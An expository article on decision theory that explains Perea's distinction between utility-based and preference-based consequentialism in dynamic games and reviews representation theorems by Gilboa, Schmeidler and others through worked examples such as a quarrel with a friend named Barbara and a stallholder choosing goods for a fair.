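# When Expected Utility Depends Only on Consequences: Representation Theorems for Consequentialist Preferences

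## Acts, beliefs and consequences

In decision theory, consequentialism is the assumption that a person judges an act only by its possible consequences. Economists and game theorists usually express this by having the decision maker assign a number, called a utility, to each consequence and prefer the act whose average utility is higher, given her beliefs. The assumption can also be stated without utilities, by requiring that her ranking of two acts depend only on how probable each act makes each consequence. The first version always implies the second, but Perea (2025) showed in *Consequentialism in dynamic games* that in some games the second does not imply the first.

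Perea's result belongs to the work on representation theorems, which derive the existence of a utility function from facts about a person's preferences. Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954, and in 1988 Peter Hammond used premises about decision trees to argue for a utility function on consequences. Perea builds on a framework that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 2003, in which the decision maker ranks her acts for every belief she might hold.

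In decision theory, consequentialism constrains only how a person's preferences over acts relate to the consequences she expects from them, whatever she values. It includes no claim about right and wrong, unlike the moral doctrine covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, on which the rightness of an act depends only on consequences.

### Acts, states and expected utility

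The philosopher Thoma's survey chapter in *Decision Theory* opens with the choice between living on a boat in the Caribbean for a year and staying in one's home town. How the year turns out depends on whether the boat is seaworthy, which the person choosing does not know.

| | The boat is seaworthy | The boat is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Live aboard** | a year afloat, boat intact: 200 | a year afloat, boat damaged by storms: 20 |
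| **Stay at home** | life as usual: 100 | life as usual: 100 |

The rows are acts, the options the decision maker ranks. The columns are states, the ways the world may be that lie outside her control and matter to the result. An act and a state together fix a consequence, here a few words of description, and the number after it is the utility. A belief is a probability distribution over the states. If she gives the boat an even chance of being seaworthy, living aboard has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home has 100, so she should go. In general, write β(s) for the probability of state s, and u(a, s) for the number in the row of act a and the column of state s. The expected utility of act a at belief β is then

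EU(a, β) = Σ β(s) · u(a, s), with the sum running over all states s.

Thoma works the example at even odds, but the same four utilities can be used with any other probability. Let p be the probability that the boat is seaworthy. Living aboard has an expected utility of 20 + 180p, which exceeds the 100 from staying at home when p is above 4/9. Someone with the same tastes who puts p at 40% instead of 50% stays at home, because the boat's expected utility is then only 92.

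A *conditional preference relation* assigns a ranking of the acts to every possible belief. A *utility table* assigns a number to every pair of an act and a state, and any such table generates a conditional preference relation through the formula above. A utility table is an *expected utility representation* of a decision maker's preferences if its expected values reproduce her ranking of the acts at every belief.

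Nothing in the arithmetic requires two cells with the same consequence to hold the same number. Thoma's table has that feature, since life as usual is worth 100 whether or not the boat would have floated. Imagine someone who enjoys life as usual a little more when the boat she turned down was rotten, and who therefore enters 110 in the bottom right-hand cell. The formula works as well as it did before, but utility in her table no longer depends on the consequence alone. (A different table, with equal numbers for equal consequences, might still produce the same rankings, so one look at her numbers does not settle what kind of preferences she has.)

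The formula also applies the same probabilities to every row, which makes sense only if choosing an act does not make a state more or less likely. Suppose that moving aboard made the boat more likely to be seaworthy. A decision maker who used the same probabilities for both rows might then stay at home for fear of a leak that moving aboard would have made less likely. Thoma describes two remedies. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the main rival to Savage's theory, made the probabilities conditional on the act. Savage asked the decision maker to describe her acts and states so that her choice does not affect the probabilities of the states, which is easy to do in games.

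### What a representation theorem does

In the boat example, we started with numbers and derived the rankings from them. A representation theorem starts instead with conditions on preferences, stated without numbers. The theorem is that whenever a person's preferences meet these conditions, there exist numbers that reproduce those preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts with the simplest case, a finite set of options and no uncertainty. A person's preference relation is complete if, for any two options, she finds at least one as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. A utility function that gives higher numbers to preferred options exists exactly when both conditions hold. Together, the conditions let one rank the options from worst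 to best, perhaps with ties, and use each option's rank as its utility.

Numbers obtained in this way only show the order of the options, so averaging them is not meaningful. For example, if four options are numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5, an even chance of the options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of those numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the top number from 5 to 10 leaves the order unchanged, so the new numbers represent the preferences just as well, but the second gamble now averages 5 and ranks above the first. A theorem about expected utility therefore needs more than the order of riskless options.

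John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities, to measure the relative distances between options as well as their order. Suppose you would rather visit Cardiff than Bangkok, and Bangkok than Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but the relative distances between the options are fixed. Their 1944 theorem gives conditions on preferences over lotteries under which such a scale exists.

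Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, while Savage derived both a probability function and a utility function from a person's preferences among acts whose consequences depend on unknown states. Gilboa and Schmeidler also take beliefs as given, but they require the decision maker to rank the acts under every possible belief, and from these rankings they derive a utility for each act in each state. Perea's *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity* (2025) uses the same setting and gives conditions that, when no act is weakly dominated, hold exactly when a conditional preference relation has an expected utility representation. An act is weakly dominated if some other act is at least as good under every belief and better under some belief.

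A conditional preference relation is complete at every belief, including beliefs that the decision maker finds absurd and will never hold. This is a strong assumption, since completeness is contentious even for a single ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people live to sixty, and many philosophers hold that rationality does not require anyone to have a view on how they compare. Completeness at every belief is easier to accept in a game, because a player has good reason to consider what she would do under different expectations about the other players.

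Decision theorists also disagree about what utilities are. Realists, in Thoma's terms, take utility to be a psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, that exists independently of any representation theorem. Constructivists take it to be a convenient way of representing preferences. Savage presented his theory in the constructivist way, and on that reading a person whose preferences violate the axioms has no utilities. A realist can ask directly whether a person's utility depends only on consequences, but for a constructivist that question has no content until someone specifies which condition on preferences it stands for.

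### A game form as a decision table

A game is a decision problem in which the uncertainty is about other people. Perea describes one by a *dynamic game form*, which is Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's textbook definition without the utilities. It consists of the set of players and the rules about who can do what, and when. A history is a list of the moves made so far, and the game begins with the empty history. After each history, the rules specify which players must move, possibly several at once, and give each a finite set of actions. A history after which nobody moves is a terminal history, and it records the full sequence of moves in the game.

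An *information set* is a group of histories that a player cannot tell apart when she moves, so the rules must offer her the same actions after each of them. A game form satisfies *perfect recall* if every player always remembers her own past actions and whatever she knew about her opponents' past actions. It has *observed past choices* if every player knows all earlier choices when she moves, so each information set contains a single history. If two people write down bids in turn and the second has not seen the first bid, the game form satisfies perfect recall but does not have observed past choices.

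A strategy is a plan that picks an action at each information set where the player may have to move, except those that her own earlier choices in the plan rule out. (Many authors call this a plan of action, and use "strategy" only for a list of actions that also covers the ruled-out information sets.) Together, one strategy for each player leads to exactly one terminal history.

From one player's side, then, the game form is a decision table. Her acts are her own strategies, the states are the combinations of strategies her opponents might be following, and her belief is a probability distribution over those combinations. The definition allows any distribution, so if she has several opponents, she may believe their choices are correlated. The worry about acts that influence states also goes away, because an opponent's strategy already includes his reply to each of her moves. Her choice determines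 which of his replies she sees but doesn't change his strategy, so she can use the same probabilities for every row.

### Barbara and the door

In Perea's main example, a calm discussion with your friend Barbara has turned into a quarrel. You can stay in the room, leave quietly, or leave and slam the door. If you stay, Barbara will either start shouting at you or teach you a lesson without raising her voice.

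You have three strategies: stay, leave and slam the door, or leave quietly. Barbara has two, because she only chooses whether to shout if you stay. Both of you always know what has happened so far, so this game form satisfies perfect recall and has observed past choices. Your decision table has six cells, in three rows and two columns. But the game has only four terminal histories, because Barbara has no move after you leave, so her strategy doesn't affect what happens.

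The game form does not determine what you care about in all this. For that Perea adds a *consequence structure*: a finite set of consequences, and a rule which assigns one of them to every combination of strategies. He treats it as personal to the player, a record of what she thinks important when she evaluates her own strategies. In classical game theory the usual choice is the *realization-based consequence structure*, where the consequence is simply the terminal history. For the quarrel it looks like this:

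| Realization-based | Barbara would shout | Barbara would not shout |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | z1 | z2 |
| **Leave, slam the door** | z3 | z3 |
| **Leave quietly** | z4 | z4 |

Someone who still cares, after leaving, about what Barbara would have done needs a finer structure, with a separate consequence for every cell:

| Finer structure | Barbara would shout | Barbara would not shout |
|---|---|---|
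| **Stay** | c1 | c2 |
| **Leave, slam the door** | c3 | c4 |
| **Leave quietly** | c5 | c6 |

In c3, you slam the door on a friend who was about to shout at you, and in c4, you slam it on a friend who would have kept her voice down. Anyone watching from the corridor would see the same thing in both cases.

Suppose you have decided to leave and only have to choose whether to slam the door. You would slam it if you believed that Barbara would have shouted at you had you stayed, and you would leave quietly if you believed that she would not have. This preference is fairly ordinary, but is it consequentialist?

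Under the first table, slamming the door leads to z3 for certain and leaving quietly leads to z4 for certain, whatever you believe about Barbara. An act's *induced lottery* under a belief is the probability distribution over consequences that the act yields under that belief. Each of your two acts has the same induced lottery at every belief, yet your ranking of them changes with your belief, so it must depend on something other than these consequences. Under the second table, you are comparing c3 with c5 if you are sure that Barbara would have shouted, and c4 with c6 if you are sure that she would not. Because these are different pairs of consequences, it is not odd to prefer slamming the door in one comparison and not in the other.

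The same person with the same preferences thus counts as a consequentialist under one structure but not the other, so Perea defines both versions of consequentialism relative to a consequence structure. He calls the move from the first table to the second "consequentialization". How freely one may make this move is disputed.

### Utilities at the end of the tree

Game theorists normally draw a game as a tree and write each player's utilities at the terminal histories. Every such tree presupposes a strong form of consequentialism, but the practice is so familiar that, as Perea remarks, game theorists have seldom discussed consequentialism explicitly.

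In the quarrel example, writing utilities at the end points means filling six cells with only four numbers. If w(z3) is your utility for slamming the door and w(z4) your utility for leaving quietly, then w(z3) goes into both cells of the second row and w(z4) into both cells of the third. You then prefer slamming the door at every belief if w(z3) is larger, prefer leaving quietly at every belief if w(z4) is larger, and are always indifferent if they are equal. No choice of the four numbers makes your ranking between these two acts depend on what Barbara would have done, so a game theorist who writes utilities this way rules out your preferences before the analysis begins.

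This loss may seem minor, because the preferences in question violate consequentialism if the consequences are the moves actually made, and a modeller who wants to allow for them can use the finer structure. A harder case is a player whose rankings come from some utility table and whose ranking of any two strategies depends only on the lotteries they induce over terminal histories. She fully satisfies the informal idea of consequentialism. If some assignment of utilities to terminal histories could always reproduce her rankings at every belief, using such utilities would be a harmless way to express consequentialism. In games where no such utilities exist, the tree imposes a further assumption on her preferences, which the modeller needs to justify separately.

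## From rankings at every belief to a table of utilities

A conditional preference relation contains a ranking for every belief, and even with two states there are infinitely many beliefs. In *Decision Problems*, a chapter of a textbook on games, Perea (2025) uses an expected utility representation to condense these rankings into a finite matrix of utilities. He assumes throughout the book that such a representation exists, but some conditional preference relations have none, because no single matrix yields their rankings at every belief.

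With both expected utilities moved to one side, a table represents a person's preferences if, for any two acts a and b and any belief β, she finds a at least as good as b exactly when

Σ β(s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0, with the sum running over all states s.

Utilities appear in this formula only as differences between two acts in the same state, so we have to recover those differences to build a table from someone's rankings.

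### What a tie reveals

Suppose that a stallholder must decide what to sell at tomorrow's fair, which may be sunny or rainy. For sandwiches and soup, her utilities are:

| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| **Sandwiches** | 4 | 0 |
| **Soup** | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability of sun, sandwiches have an expected utility of 4p and soup has an expected utility of 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/5. She prefers sandwiches when p is above 1/5 and soup when p is below it.

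Now suppose we know only her rankings. Let x be the advantage of sandwiches over soup in the sun, and y the advantage of soup over sandwiches in the rain. Because she is indifferent at p = 1/5, x/5 equals 4y/5, so x is four times y. In general, a tie at probability p gives the ratio x/y = (1 − p)/p. Her rankings of these two acts contain no further information about her utilities. For example, a table with 40 in the sun and 3 in the rain for sandwiches, and 0 in the sun and 13 in the rain for soup, has advantages of 40 and 10, so it represents the same preferences.

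A third act adds information. Let ice cream have utility 6 in the sun and −1 in the rain. Soup and ice cream then tie at p = 1/4, and sandwiches and ice cream at p = 1/3. Each tie fixes a ratio, so if we write the difference in the sun first and the difference in the rain second, we know that

- sandwiches minus soup is some positive multiple of (4, −1),
- soup minus ice cream is some positive multiple of (−3, 1),
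- sandwiches minus ice cream is some positive multiple of (−2, 1).

In any utility table, the first difference plus the second must equal the third. That happens only when the multiples are in the proportion 1 : 2 : 1, since (4, −1) + 2 · (−3, 1) = (−2, 1). The three ties together therefore determine the relative sizes of the differences, which no single tie can do. Finding a utility table always means choosing a scale for each pair of acts so that the differences add up.

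### Gilboa and Schmeidler's four conditions

In *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, the working paper behind their 2003 article, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001) showed that the problem has a solution whenever the rankings satisfy four conditions.

*Order* requires the ranking at each belief to be complete and transitive, which is already part of the definition of a conditional preference relation.

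*Combination* requires that if the decision maker finds a at least as good as b at two beliefs, she also finds it at least as good at every mixture of them. If her preference is strict at one of the two beliefs, it must be strict at every belief between them. A seller violates this condition if she would choose soup over sandwiches whenever she was sure of the weather, but sandwiches when she was unsure. She may dislike selling soup without knowing the weather, but no utility table can express that dislike, because an action's expected utility at a mixture of two beliefs is a weighted average of its expected utilities at those beliefs.

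*Continuity* rules out jumps in preference. If she strictly prefers a to b at some belief, she must still prefer a after moving a small enough distance towards any other belief. A stallholder violates continuity if she prefers to sell ice cream when certain of sun but prefers soup given any doubt, however small.

*Diversity* requires that, for any four acts and each of the 24 ways to order them without ties, she ranks them that way at some belief. If she has fewer than four acts, every strict ordering of them must occur at some belief.

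A conditional preference relation that meets all four conditions has an expected utility representation. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the resulting table "almost-unique" because it will still represent the same preferences only if one multiplies all its entries by the same positive number or adds a constant to a whole column.

Suppose that neither of two acts, a and b, weakly dominates the other and that the decision maker is not always indifferent between them. The combination and continuity conditions then ensure that a flat boundary separates the beliefs at which she prefers a from those at which she prefers b. With two states, the boundary is a single probability, such as 1/5. With three states, we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and the boundary is a straight line across the triangle. In both cases, the boundary fixes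 the utility differences between the two acts up to a positive multiple.

Diversity makes it possible to choose the multiples consistently. If all six orderings of three acts occur, the boundary between a and b must cross the boundary between b and c. At the crossing, the decision maker is indifferent between a and b and between b and c, so by transitivity she is indifferent between a and c. The third boundary therefore passes through the same point, which allows the three differences to add up. With a fourth act, the scales that suit one group of three might conflict with the scales that suit another. Diversity over four acts prevents such conflicts, and no condition on five acts is needed because any conflict would show up among four.

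### How much diversity excludes

Every conditional preference relation with an expected utility representation satisfies order, combination and continuity. Many violate diversity, including the stallholder's. As the chance of sun rises from 0 to 1, she goes through these rankings:

| Chance of sun | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | Soup | Sandwiches | Ice cream |
| Between 1/5 and 1/4 | Sandwiches | Soup | Ice cream |
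| Between 1/4 and 1/3 | Sandwiches | Ice cream | Soup |
| Above 1/3 | Ice cream | Sandwiches | Soup |

Sandwiches never come last, because they are the cautious choice and one of the other two goods is a worse bet whatever the forecast. Two of the six orderings are therefore missing. Each good is best at some belief, so none of her acts is weakly dominated.

With two states, no choice of utilities can produce all six orderings of three acts. The beliefs lie along an interval, and each of the three pairs of acts changes order at most once along it. Three changes divide the interval into at most four pieces, so at most four of the orderings can occur. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem therefore does not cover the quarrel with Barbara, in which you have three strategies and she has two.

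With three states, three acts can produce all six orderings, but four acts cannot produce all 24. Four acts form six pairs, which give six straight lines across the triangle of beliefs. Six lines that all cross at separate points divide the plane into 22 regions. But because of transitivity, the three lines for any three acts must meet at a single point, and each such meeting removes one region. Four acts contain four sets of three, so at most 18 regions remain, and hence at most 18 orderings, with fewer if some of the lines cross outside the triangle. A player with four or more strategies can therefore satisfy diversity only if her opponents have at least four strategy combinations between them.

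Perea makes this his main complaint about the theorem: diversity excludes many natural cases even when no act is weakly dominated. But we cannot simply drop it. Suppose the stallholder can also sell sun hats, with utility 7 in the sun and −2 in the rain. Her four acts now tie at the following chances of sun:

| Pair of acts | Chance of sun at which they tie |
|---|---|
| Sandwiches and soup | 20% |
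| Soup and ice cream | 25% |
| Soup and sun hats | 30% |
| Sandwiches and ice cream | 33⅓% |
| Sandwiches and sun hats | 40% |
| Ice cream and sun hats | 50% |

A second stallholder agrees with the first about everything except the last line. She is indifferent between ice cream and sun hats when the chance of sun is 45%. As the chance of sun rises, she goes through the same sequence of rankings as the first stallholder but makes the last switch a little earlier. Her rankings are complete and transitive at every belief, and they satisfy combination and continuity. Yet no utility table represents them. Her ties among soup, sandwiches and ice cream fix those three rows, up to a common factor and a constant added to each column. Her ties between sun hats and each of soup and sandwiches then force the last row to be (7, −2). With that row, ice cream and sun hats tie only when the chance of sun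 is 50%, not 45%.

This happens because four acts have six ties, one for each pair, but the table has only five numbers that matter. Its four rows and two columns give eight entries, but the two column constants and the common factor are arbitrary. Six ties that depend on only five numbers must satisfy an equation.

### Linear preference intensity

Perea replaces diversity with two conditions, three-choice and four-choice linear preference intensity. ("Choice" is his word for an act.) Both rest on the idea that a person prefers one act to another with a certain intensity, which varies linearly with her belief. In a given state, the intensity is the utility difference between the two acts. The first stallholder prefers sandwiches to soup with intensity 4 if she is sure of sun and −1 if she is sure of rain (the minus sign means she prefers soup). Because intensity is linear in belief, it is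 1.5 at even odds, halfway between the two values.

We cannot read intensities off her rankings directly, but linearity restricts where ties can occur, and ties are part of the rankings. Take four acts a, b, c and d, and let t(ab) be the chance of sun at which a and b tie, and so on for the other pairs. When the six ties fall at different probabilities, linear intensities require that

[t(ab) − t(bc)] · [t(ac) − t(cd)] · [t(ad) − t(bd)] = [t(ab) − t(bd)] · [t(ac) − t(bc)] · [t(ad) − t(cd)].

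At the belief where b and c tie, the intensity of a over b must equal the intensity of a over c. Both intensities change at a constant rate as the chance of sun rises, and each is zero where its own pair ties, so the three ties among a, b and c determine the ratio of the two rates. In the same way, the ties among a, c and d give the ratio of the rates for c and d, and those among a, b and d give the ratio for d and b. The product of the three ratios is 1 because each rate appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Rearranging this product gives the equation.

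Let a be sandwiches, b soup, c ice cream and d sun hats. For the first stallholder, both sides of the equation equal 1/1200. For the second, whose tie is at 45%, the left side is 7/12000 and the right side is 5/12000, so she violates the condition. When there are more than two states, the equation has to hold along every straight line of beliefs on which all six ties occur.

The condition on three acts matters only when there are at least three states, because it compares parallel lines of beliefs. Suppose that the fair might also be windy. In the first case, there is no chance of wind, and the stallholder's ties are as before: sandwiches and soup at a 20% chance of sun, soup and ice cream at 25%, and sandwiches and ice cream at 33⅓%. The tie between soup and ice cream is 3/8 of the way from 20% to 33⅓%. In the second case, the chance of wind is fixed at one half, and sun and rain share the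 other half. Moving probability from rain to sun has the same effect on each intensity in both cases, because an intensity that is linear in the belief changes at the same rate along parallel lines. The tie between soup and ice cream must therefore again be 3/8 of the way between the other two. If sandwiches and soup tie at a 20% chance of sun, and sandwiches and ice cream at 40%, soup and ice cream must tie at 27.5%.

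As an equation, with a prime marking the ties on the second line, the requirement is

[t(ab) − t(bc)] · [t′(ab) − t′(ac)] = [t′(ab) − t′(bc)] · [t(ab) − t(ac)].

Someone who puts the tie between soup and ice cream at 30% in the second case can still satisfy order, combination and continuity, but she has no utility table. In the triangle of beliefs, the three-act condition requires that the three boundary lines, extended beyond the triangle, either meet in one point or are all parallel. When the lines meet inside the triangle, transitivity already guarantees a common meeting point. The three-act condition is needed when they meet outside it, where there are no beliefs and hence no rankings for transitivity to apply to. Gilboa and Schmeidler could do without it because their diversity condition ensures that all the meeting points are inside the triangle.

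Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions are sufficient for a representation, but one of them, diversity, is not necessary. Perea proves that his own conditions are both sufficient and necessary when no act is weakly dominated. They therefore hold in every such case that has a utility table, including the stallholder's and the quarrel with Barbara.

The wider coverage comes with some loss of plausibility. It is easy to explain what is wrong with intransitive rankings, but harder to say what the second stallholder has done wrong, since her ranking at each chance of sun is coherent and every pair of goods changes places once, in a sensible direction. The objection must be that her preference intensities do not vary linearly with probability, and a critic of expected utility could reply that this linearity is most of what the theory claims.

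### Why weakly dominated acts cause trouble

Linear preference intensity restricts ties, and two acts may have no tie if one dominates the other. Suppose a third stallholder agrees with the first about the first five ties in the table, but prefers ice cream to sun hats at every chance of sun. Her rankings are complete and transitive, and satisfy combination and continuity. Any utility table that fits the five ties would also have to make ice cream and sun hats tie at 50%, so she has no utility table either. But an equation in six ties cannot exclude her, because she has only five. For her, sun hats are a weakly dominated act, and Perea's theorem does not cover such cases.

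If neither of two acts weakly dominates the other, the decision maker either is indifferent between them at every belief or prefers one at some belief and the other at another. In the second case, continuity guarantees a belief between those two at which the decision maker is indifferent, and the equations apply there.

The restriction matters in practice because dominated strategies are common in games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If a player ranks defection above cooperation at every belief, many different utility tables represent her preferences. One table may give defection an advantage of 1 if the opponent cooperates and 5 if he defects, and another may reverse these numbers, but both produce the same rankings. Since there is no belief at which she is indifferent, nothing fixes the ratio of the two advantages, and her preferences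 don't determine how much more she gains from defecting in one state than in the other.

### How far the rankings determine the table

There are two ways to change a utility table without changing any ranking. One is to multiply every entry by the same positive number. The other is to add a *column constant*, a number that goes onto every entry in one state's column. If we add k(s) to the column for state s, the expected utility of every act rises by the same amount, Σ β(s) · k(s), so no act overtakes another. Together, the two operations turn a table u into

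v(a, s) = m · u(a, s) + k(s), with m greater than 0.

For example, doubling the stallholder's utilities, then adding 1 in the sun and 3 in the rain, gives (9, 3) for sandwiches, (1, 5) for soup and (13, 1) for ice cream. The ties are still at 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3.

The constants may differ between columns, so utilities can be meaningfully compared within a column but not along a row. In the sun, the gap between ice cream and soup is one and a half times the gap between sandwiches and soup in every table that represents the stallholder's preferences. Her original table gives sandwiches 4 in the sun and 0 in the rain, but if we add 10 to the rainy column, sandwiches seem better in the rain. We cannot tell from her rankings whether she is happier selling sandwiches on a sunny day or on a rainy one, because she never chooses the weather.

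We can use the same freedom to answer a remaining question about the boat example, in which one person entered both 100 and 110 for the same consequence, life as usual. Subtracting 10 from both entries in the second column gives staying at home a utility of 100 in both states and lowers the utility of living on the rotten boat from 20 to 10. Her rankings do not change, and the new table is measurable with respect to consequences, meaning that any two cells with the same consequence have equal utility.

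It remains to ask when these are the only permissible changes. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea infers from the absence of weakly dominated acts that utility differences are unique up to a common positive factor. This needs one more assumption. Consider someone who can bet two units on heads, bet one unit, or not bet:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Large bet** | 2 | −2 |
| **Small bet** | 1 | −1 |
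| **No bet** | 0 | 0 |

She prefers the large bet to the small one, and the small one to none, whenever heads is more likely than tails. If tails is more likely, her order reverses, and at even odds she is indifferent among all three. No act is weakly dominated. Replacing the first row by (3, −3) leaves all her rankings the same, but it makes the gap between the large and small bets twice the gap between the small bet and no bet, whereas the two gaps were equal before. Multiplying the whole table by a common factor and adding a constant to each column therefore cannot turn one table into the other.

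The rankings don't determine the relative sizes of the utility gaps here because all three pairs of acts tie at the same belief. In the stallholder's case, we could compare the gaps because the ties came at different probabilities and the differences had to add up. Here they add up however the rows are spaced. Suppose there are at least three acts, none is weakly dominated, and no two tie at every belief. Then utility differences are unique up to a common factor exactly when, at some belief, two acts tie and a third does not tie with them. (With only two acts, the differences are always unique in this sense.) The example does not contradict Gilboa and Schmeidler's uniqueness claim, because only two of the six strict orderings occur in it, so diversity fails.

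The exception is narrow, but it matters for preference intensity. If the bettor's preferences fit both tables, it makes no sense to ask whether, given heads, she prefers the large bet to the small one more intensely than she prefers the small one to no bet.

### Preferences at beliefs nobody holds

On the morning of the fair, the stallholder has one belief about the weather and makes one choice, but both theorems start from how she would rank all her acts at every possible belief. One could object that nobody can observe most of these rankings, so we learn little about actual people from a theorem that starts from them.

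If her tastes stayed the same, observing her on many mornings with different forecasts would reveal some of her rankings but not all of them, because someone who chooses from a full menu shows only which act she ranks first. The first stallholder sells soup when the chance of sun is below 20%, then sandwiches up to 33⅓%, ice cream up to 50%, and sun hats beyond that. Her choices reveal only three of the six ties between pairs of acts. The second stallholder differs only in switching to sun hats at 45%, and her choices are exactly those of an expected utility maximiser whose utilities for sun hats are 7.1 and −1.9. Only her rankings of acts she would not choose make it impossible to give her a utility table. To observe those rankings, we would have to take the better acts off the menu. That is easy at a fair, but in a game it would mean removing some of a player's strategies, which would change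 the game.

One reply is that preferences are attitudes, not just records of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as being as much a theory of beliefs, desires and other attitudes as a theory of choice. On this view, the stallholder can rank soup and sun hats at a 30% chance of sun even if she would sell sandwiches, and we can ask her for that ranking. The reply works less well for anyone who regards utility as only a summary of choice behaviour, since they would have to accept that the summary covers choices no one will ever make.

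Hypothetical preferences are also common in this literature. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) cites Costis Skiadas, who in 1997 built a non-expected-utility model on hypothetical preferences over pairs of an act and an event. Theories that derive the belief from preference, such as Savage's, need rankings of imaginary acts, including acts that yield the same consequence in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler need rankings only of the acts the decision maker actually has, but at beliefs she does not hold. Which requirement is less objectionable depends on the application. A player trying to predict an opponent has to ask what he would do under various beliefs, since she usually does not know which one he holds, but she does not need his ranking of strategies that are not in the game.

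A game theorist who writes down a player's payoff matrix has already specified the player's ranking at every belief, because the expected utility formula generates all of them. Objecting to the rankings while using the matrix would be inconsistent, unless the numbers in the matrix come from somewhere else, such as the player's choices between lotteries with the same prizes. Gilboa and Schmeidler have a reason to distrust numbers that come from elsewhere. They want the matrix to include all the psychological and social effects of obtaining an outcome in this particular game, and a utility function measured in another context may leave these out. For example, ten pounds from a lottery may be worth less to you than ten pounds won from a rival, or more than ten pounds gained by betraying a friend.

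The same consideration limits experiments. A researcher could tell a player that a die will pick the opponent's strategy, vary the odds, and record how she ranks her own strategies at as many beliefs as the researcher wants to test. But if a die decides whether Barbara shouts, her shouting no longer expresses what she thinks of you, so you may not want to slam the door.

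## Consequentialism as a condition on utility and as a condition on preference

In the boat example, a table that assigns different utilities to the same consequence represents the same rankings as a table that assigns equal utilities. Perea therefore treats consequentialism as a property of the whole conditional preference relation. He gives two definitions, one about the tables that represent the rankings and one about the rankings themselves.

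### The two definitions

Write c(a, s) for the consequence that act a yields in state s. A conditional preference relation satisfies *utility-based consequentialism* relative to a consequence structure if it has at least one expected utility representation u for which

u(a, s) = u(b, t) whenever c(a, s) = c(b, t),

whatever the acts a and b and the states s and t. In other words, some table that represents the preferences is measurable with respect to consequences. We can then replace the table by a shorter list w, with one utility w(x) for each consequence x, and fill in every cell by looking up its consequence. If the consequences are terminal histories, w is the list of numbers that game theorists write at the ends of a tree.

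The definition of *preference-based consequentialism* contains no utilities. It uses the induced lottery, in which a consequence x has the probability

P(a, β)(x) = Σ β(s), with the sum running over the states s in which c(a, s) = x.

A conditional preference relation satisfies preference-based consequentialism if, for any acts a, a′, b and b′ and any beliefs β and β′ with

P(a, β) = P(a′, β′) and P(b, β) = P(b′, β′),

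the person finds a at least as good as b at β exactly when she finds a′ at least as good as b′ at β′. The four acts need not all be different, and nor need the two beliefs.

For example, suppose that a stallholder cares only about her takings. Ice cream brings in £200 if it is sunny and £100 if it rains, umbrellas bring in £100 if it is sunny and £200 if it rains, and she can also rent out her stall for £140. When the chance of sun is 70%, selling ice cream gives her a 70% chance of £200 and a 30% chance of £100. Selling umbrellas gives her the same lottery when the chance of sun is 30%, and renting out the stall brings in £140 in both cases. If she prefers selling ice cream to renting out the stall at a 70% chance of sun, she must prefer selling umbrellas to renting out the stall at a 30% chance. She can like or dislike risk, but she can't treat the same pair of lotteries differently because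 of the goods or the weather that produced them.

The condition also restricts preferences at a single belief. Suppose that a and b induce the same lottery at β, and take β′ = β, a′ = b and b′ = a. The person must then find a at least as good as b exactly when she finds b at least as good as a. Since her ranking is complete, at least one of these holds, so both hold and she is indifferent between a and b.

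### Why the utility condition implies the preference condition

Suppose that a list w of utilities for consequences represents someone's preferences. Several states may lead to the same consequence under an act, and we can collect their terms in the expected utility formula:

EU(a, β) = Σ β(s) · w(c(a, s)) = Σ P(a, β)(x) · w(x),

where the first sum runs over states and the second over consequences. The act and the belief enter the second sum only through the induced lottery. If P(a, β) = P(a′, β′), then a has the same expected utility at β as a′ has at β′. If P(b, β) = P(b′, β′) as well, the same goes for b and b′. So a has at least the expected utility of b at β exactly when a′ has at least that of b′ at β′, which is what preference-based consequentialism requires.

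The argument works for every consequence structure, whether or not any act is weakly dominated. The sum over consequences gives every lottery a number that is linear in the probabilities. This puts all lotteries on one scale, including pairs that the person never has to compare at any one belief. Preference-based consequentialism requires neither the linearity nor the common scale, so someone whose preferences lack either one can satisfy it without satisfying the utility-based condition.

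### Utilities for the quarrel with Barbara

Perea illustrates the definitions with the following utilities:

| | Barbara would shout | Barbara would not shout |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 2 | 0 |
| **Leave, slam the door** | 3 | 2 |
| **Leave quietly** | 5 | 4 |

Take the realization-based consequence structure. Slamming the door leads to the terminal history z3 whatever Barbara would have done, but the table has a 3 in one column and a 2 in the other. Leaving quietly leads to z4, with utilities 5 and 4. The table is not measurable with respect to consequences. However, a column constant of 1 in the second column corrects both rows at once:

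| | Barbara would shout | Barbara would not shout |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 2 | 1 |
| **Leave, slam the door** | 3 | 3 |
| **Leave quietly** | 5 | 5 |

Your rankings are unchanged, and the terminal histories z1, z2, z3 and z4 now have utilities 2, 1, 3 and 5. Your preferences therefore satisfy utility-based consequentialism, and so preference-based consequentialism too.

Suppose the 3 in the original table is changed to a 6. If Barbara would have shouted, slamming the door now has utility 6 and leaving quietly has utility 5. If she would not have, the utilities are 2 and 4. You therefore prefer to slam the door when you put the probability that she would have shouted above 2/3, and to leave quietly when you put it lower. Your ranking of the two strategies changes with your belief even though the lottery each one induces stays the same. This violates preference-based consequentialism, so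 no measurable table represents your preferences.

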